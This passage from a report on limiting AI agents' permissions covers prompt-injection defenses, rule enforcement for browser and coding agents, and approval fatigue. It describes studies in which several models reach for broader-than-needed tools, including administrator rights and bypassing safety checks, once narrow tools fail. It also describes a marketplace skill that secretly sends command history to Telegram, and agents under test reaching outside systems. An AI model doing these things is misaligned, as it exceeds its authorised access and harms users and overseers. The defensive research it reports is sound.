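Attacks on real products suggest that unsafe data movement is a more common problem than a single excessive permission. Most of the eleven attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues examined violated secure information flow, which limits where data may travel, while fewer than half violated least privilege. They chose the cases to illustrate a variety of weaknesses, so the proportions may not hold for attacks in general.

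However, a company doesn't have to examine every combination of permissions. Under Meta's Rule of Two, a developer asks three questions about each tool, or 60 questions for 20 tools. Systems that track where data came from, such as CaMeL, can stop an agent from sending a private file to a website even if it has permission to read the file and post to the site.

Some combinations get past both methods. Suppose a junior employee may ask an assistant for a list of salaries by job title and starting date, without names, and may also search the staff directory. The assistant reads only trusted data and sends nothing out, so it satisfies the Rule of Two. The employee is allowed to see both sources, so a system that tracks data would not block either one. But anyone who compares the two can work out what many colleagues earn. To prevent that, someone has to notice the problem and withhold one of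 them.

### Rules for tasks nobody can foresee

Open-ended requests make it hard to decide which permissions an agent needs. Even when the task is clear, the company needs a place in the system to define and enforce those permissions.

The office assistant's policy can refer to sending email because sending email is a separate tool. A browser agent, however, may have only clicks and keystrokes. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that rules about clicks and keystrokes are brittle, while much higher-level rules may have no enforcement mechanism. A ban on clicking in one corner of the screen, for instance, would fail as soon as the website moved the button. A rule such as "buy nothing" states what the user wants, but the company can't enforce it by withholding a purchase tool, because the agent doesn't use one.

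One solution is to check the messages that the browser sends to the website. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which applies its rules to these messages because they capture an action's meaning better than clicks do. If an agent tried to delete an account, ceLLMate could block the message whether the agent had used the mouse or the keyboard. The website's developers need to provide information about what the messages do, and automatically deriving the right rules from a user's request is still a research problem. An agent that edits files in a desktop program may also not send any such messages.

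Coding agents pose a similar problem, because a short command can have effects that its text does not show. Jing's gate translates each command into a structured description of the operation, the files it affects and the program that performs it. It then allows the action, blocks it or sends it for review. The gate was right in all 61 cases of the main test, but Jing wrote both the rules and the tests. To check the tests, Jing also added 50 deliberate errors to the gate's code, and the tests caught 46.

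Jing's study is most useful for what it shows about the limits of the gate's information:

- **Earlier commands.** The gate judges consecutive commands separately, so it can miss an effect that depends on a setting changed by an earlier one.
- **Effects outside the file system.** A command that contacts a website may affect no file on the machine, which leaves the gate without a file to check.
- **The identity of a program.** A program's name doesn't establish what the program does. The gate can recognise a renamed copy from its contents, but only if someone maintains a list of known programs.
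- **Differences between systems.** Windows ignores capital letters in the names of certain settings and Linux doesn't. A rule that protects a folder through such a name on Windows may protect something else on Linux.

When the gate can't interpret a command, it refuses the command or sends it to a person. This default is safe when the gate can detect that information is missing, but it doesn't help when a command looks complete and has an effect the gate wasn't designed to check for.

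A company can still get much of the benefit of least privilege without an exact specification. Before it settles the harder cases, it can withhold permissions that office work almost certainly doesn't require, such as deleting backups or creating administrator accounts.

### Agents that take more access than they need

A company might try to avoid writing detailed rules by giving an agent broad permissions and relying on the model to choose the narrowest tool that can do the task. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this.

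Yang and colleagues built 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases and healthcare. Each scenario gave the model a task and six tools, three with narrow privileges and three with broader ones. For a question about a calendar, a narrow tool might read only the calendar, while a broad one might also read the user's email and files. Two language models and human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone, so no model needed a broad tool. The simulation made narrow tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The model had up to five turns. The researchers counted its behaviour as over-privileged if it used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

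Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of the scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small open models. The published breakdown by type of risk implies a rate of about 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models were most likely to use administrator rights or bypass a safety check, and least likely to extend an action to more users or systems than the task involved.

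Errors had a large effect on which tools GPT-5.2 chose. It chose a broad tool first in only five scenarios, but it switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. Switching can be reasonable, since a person whose first two tools had failed might also try the most powerful one. But temporary errors are common in real systems, and an attacker may be able to cause them.

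General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. AgentAlign, which trains agents to refuse harmful requests, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For a model from Mistral, that rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. These results make sense because the user requests in this benchmark are harmless, so training a model to refuse harmful requests should not make it refuse these.

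Yang and colleagues also told models to prefer narrow tools and to retry at the same level before using a broader one, which lowered the rate, but less so once tools began to fail. Training for this specific behaviour worked better. The researchers showed three Qwen models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for completing tasks with narrow tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.0%, and two smaller models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%. The models' scores on general tests changed little.

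The experiment used simulated tools and did not include the newest models, so the rates may not apply to current products. The results are still a good reason not to rely on the model to avoid broader tools than it needs. If the assistant has only the calendar tool, an error can't lead it to read the manager's email. A model that chooses unnecessarily broad tools may also write unnecessarily broad rules, which is a concern for systems such as Progent, where a model writes the permissions.

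Software that a user adds to an agent can also give it more access than it needs. An agent skill is a package of instructions and, often, code for a particular kind of task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called "deep-work" that records periods of concentrated work and charts them. When a user asks for the past week's chart, the skill also tells the agent to send the report to an outside account on Telegram, a messaging service. It also tells the agent to collect network settings and the user's command history to send.

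Wu and colleagues consider an action over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it or the task could succeed without it. Their system, SkillScope, looks for suspicious actions in a skill, generates tasks that would trigger them, and runs each task again with the action removed. Uploading a report is legitimate if the user asked to share it, but excessive if the user wanted a summary on their own computer. A permission that the user grants once, when installing the skill, can't distinguish between these cases.

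SkillScope classified 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, nearly one in ten, as over-privileged. The true share could be much lower. On a hand-labelled sample of 100 over-privileged and 100 harmless skills, SkillScope had an F1 score of 94.53%, which corresponds to 95 correct detections and six false alarms. If it also wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless skills in the marketplaces, about 3,900 of the 6,590 would be false alarms. Six errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and SkillScope may be more accurate on ordinary skills than on the sample.

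Wu and colleagues also modified skills so that an excessive action would run only when the user's task called for it. In their tests, this reduced excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agents still completed every legitimate task. Permissions that depend on the task can therefore restrict agents without making them much less useful, although about one in nine excessive actions remained.

The boundary that enforces permissions can be faulty. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems. One case was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which Help Net Security cites. A company can add a separate network limit or sandbox in case one boundary fails, but either one could have flaws.

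### What restrictions ask of people

Restrictions often make an agent less useful, as CaMeL's results on banking tasks showed, and people then have to do the work it no longer can. If the restrictions bother a company's staff more than the risk does, the staff may loosen them.

People who receive too many approval requests may begin to grant them without reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. In Jing's tests, the gate produced 532 review requests across 65 commands. None concerned a real action; they were all triggered by comments and other text around the commands. Answering them at ten seconds each would have taken a person almost an hour and a half.

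When Jing configured the system to block everything that needed review, it blocked all eight harmless commands. After Jing removed the surrounding text, the same setting blocked none of them and still blocked every harmful one. This suggests that better design can reduce the number of requests for review without weakening protection, but the test didn't measure fatigue because no people took part.

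Many organisations don't ask people to approve AI actions. Only 36% of respondents in ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) said people approve most AI-generated actions before they happen. Employees may also ignore the rules. In a survey by Delinea, an identity-security vendor, 76% of respondents said they had bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026).

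Permissions can also outlast the task that justified them. In Delinea's survey, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisation had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. An agent that works with its user's permissions may also have access that the user acquired over years in different jobs. For example, if the office assistant's manager once worked in personnel, the assistant could possibly open old disciplinary files.

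In an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. But when they named their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicit permissions, which ranked last, while guardrails built into the AI ranked near the top.

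Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at the security company Illumio, says that companies struggle to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt a useful one. They plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but in his experience that day "rarely comes". Illumio, which appears to be behind the survey, sells software that limits which systems can connect to one another, so it benefits when companies conclude that guardrails aren't enough. The ranking may also exaggerate the neglect of access limits. Respondents could name only two controls, and outside containment, another way to restrict what an agent can reach, also ranked near the top.

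The research firm EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, another security vendor. It found that 94% were confident that their agents did not have excessive permissions, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access, according to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, most respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. All of these surveys depend on people's accounts of their own organisations, and several come from companies with products to sell. Still, the confidence of EMA's respondents is hard to reconcile with the practices they described.

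A company gets no protection from limits it never sets, though poor adoption doesn't refute the principle of least privilege. Toolkits have the same limitation. Microsoft's injection detector, for example, did nothing until a developer connected it. Nandakumara advises starting with the agent that can reach data the company can't risk losing, writing down the three or four things it needs to do, and blocking the rest. This is easier than designing permissions for every agent at once. If those permissions expired by default, nobody would have to remember to remove them.

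### What detectors still add

Detectors can examine the content of a permitted action and estimate whether it fits the task. A rule can check that everyone receiving the note about frozen spending is on the budget list, while a second model such as AlignmentCheck might detect that the manager never asked the assistant to announce a freeze. A coding agent needs permission to write code, and a scanner such as CodeShield can check that code for security flaws. A company that lets a chatbot post in public may want a content filter to catch insults, because an access rule only controls whether the chatbot can post.

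Iyer and Babu likewise describe their method as complementary to guardrails, which judge the actions an agent can still attempt.

Restricting permissions can also reduce the work of reviewing false alarms. The company that scanned one million documents a day needed about 21 people to do this. Suppose its agents can do serious harm only by sending email, and they send 5,000 emails a day. If AlignmentCheck wrongly flagged 4% of these emails (slightly worse than its result in Meta's tests), it would produce about 200 false alarms a day. One person spending a minute on each could review them in less than three and a half hours.

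AlignmentCheck would still miss perhaps one harmful email in five, and more if attackers adapted to it. But under the office assistant's policy, an email sent without the manager's approval can go only to people on the budget list, with the October budget as its only attachment.
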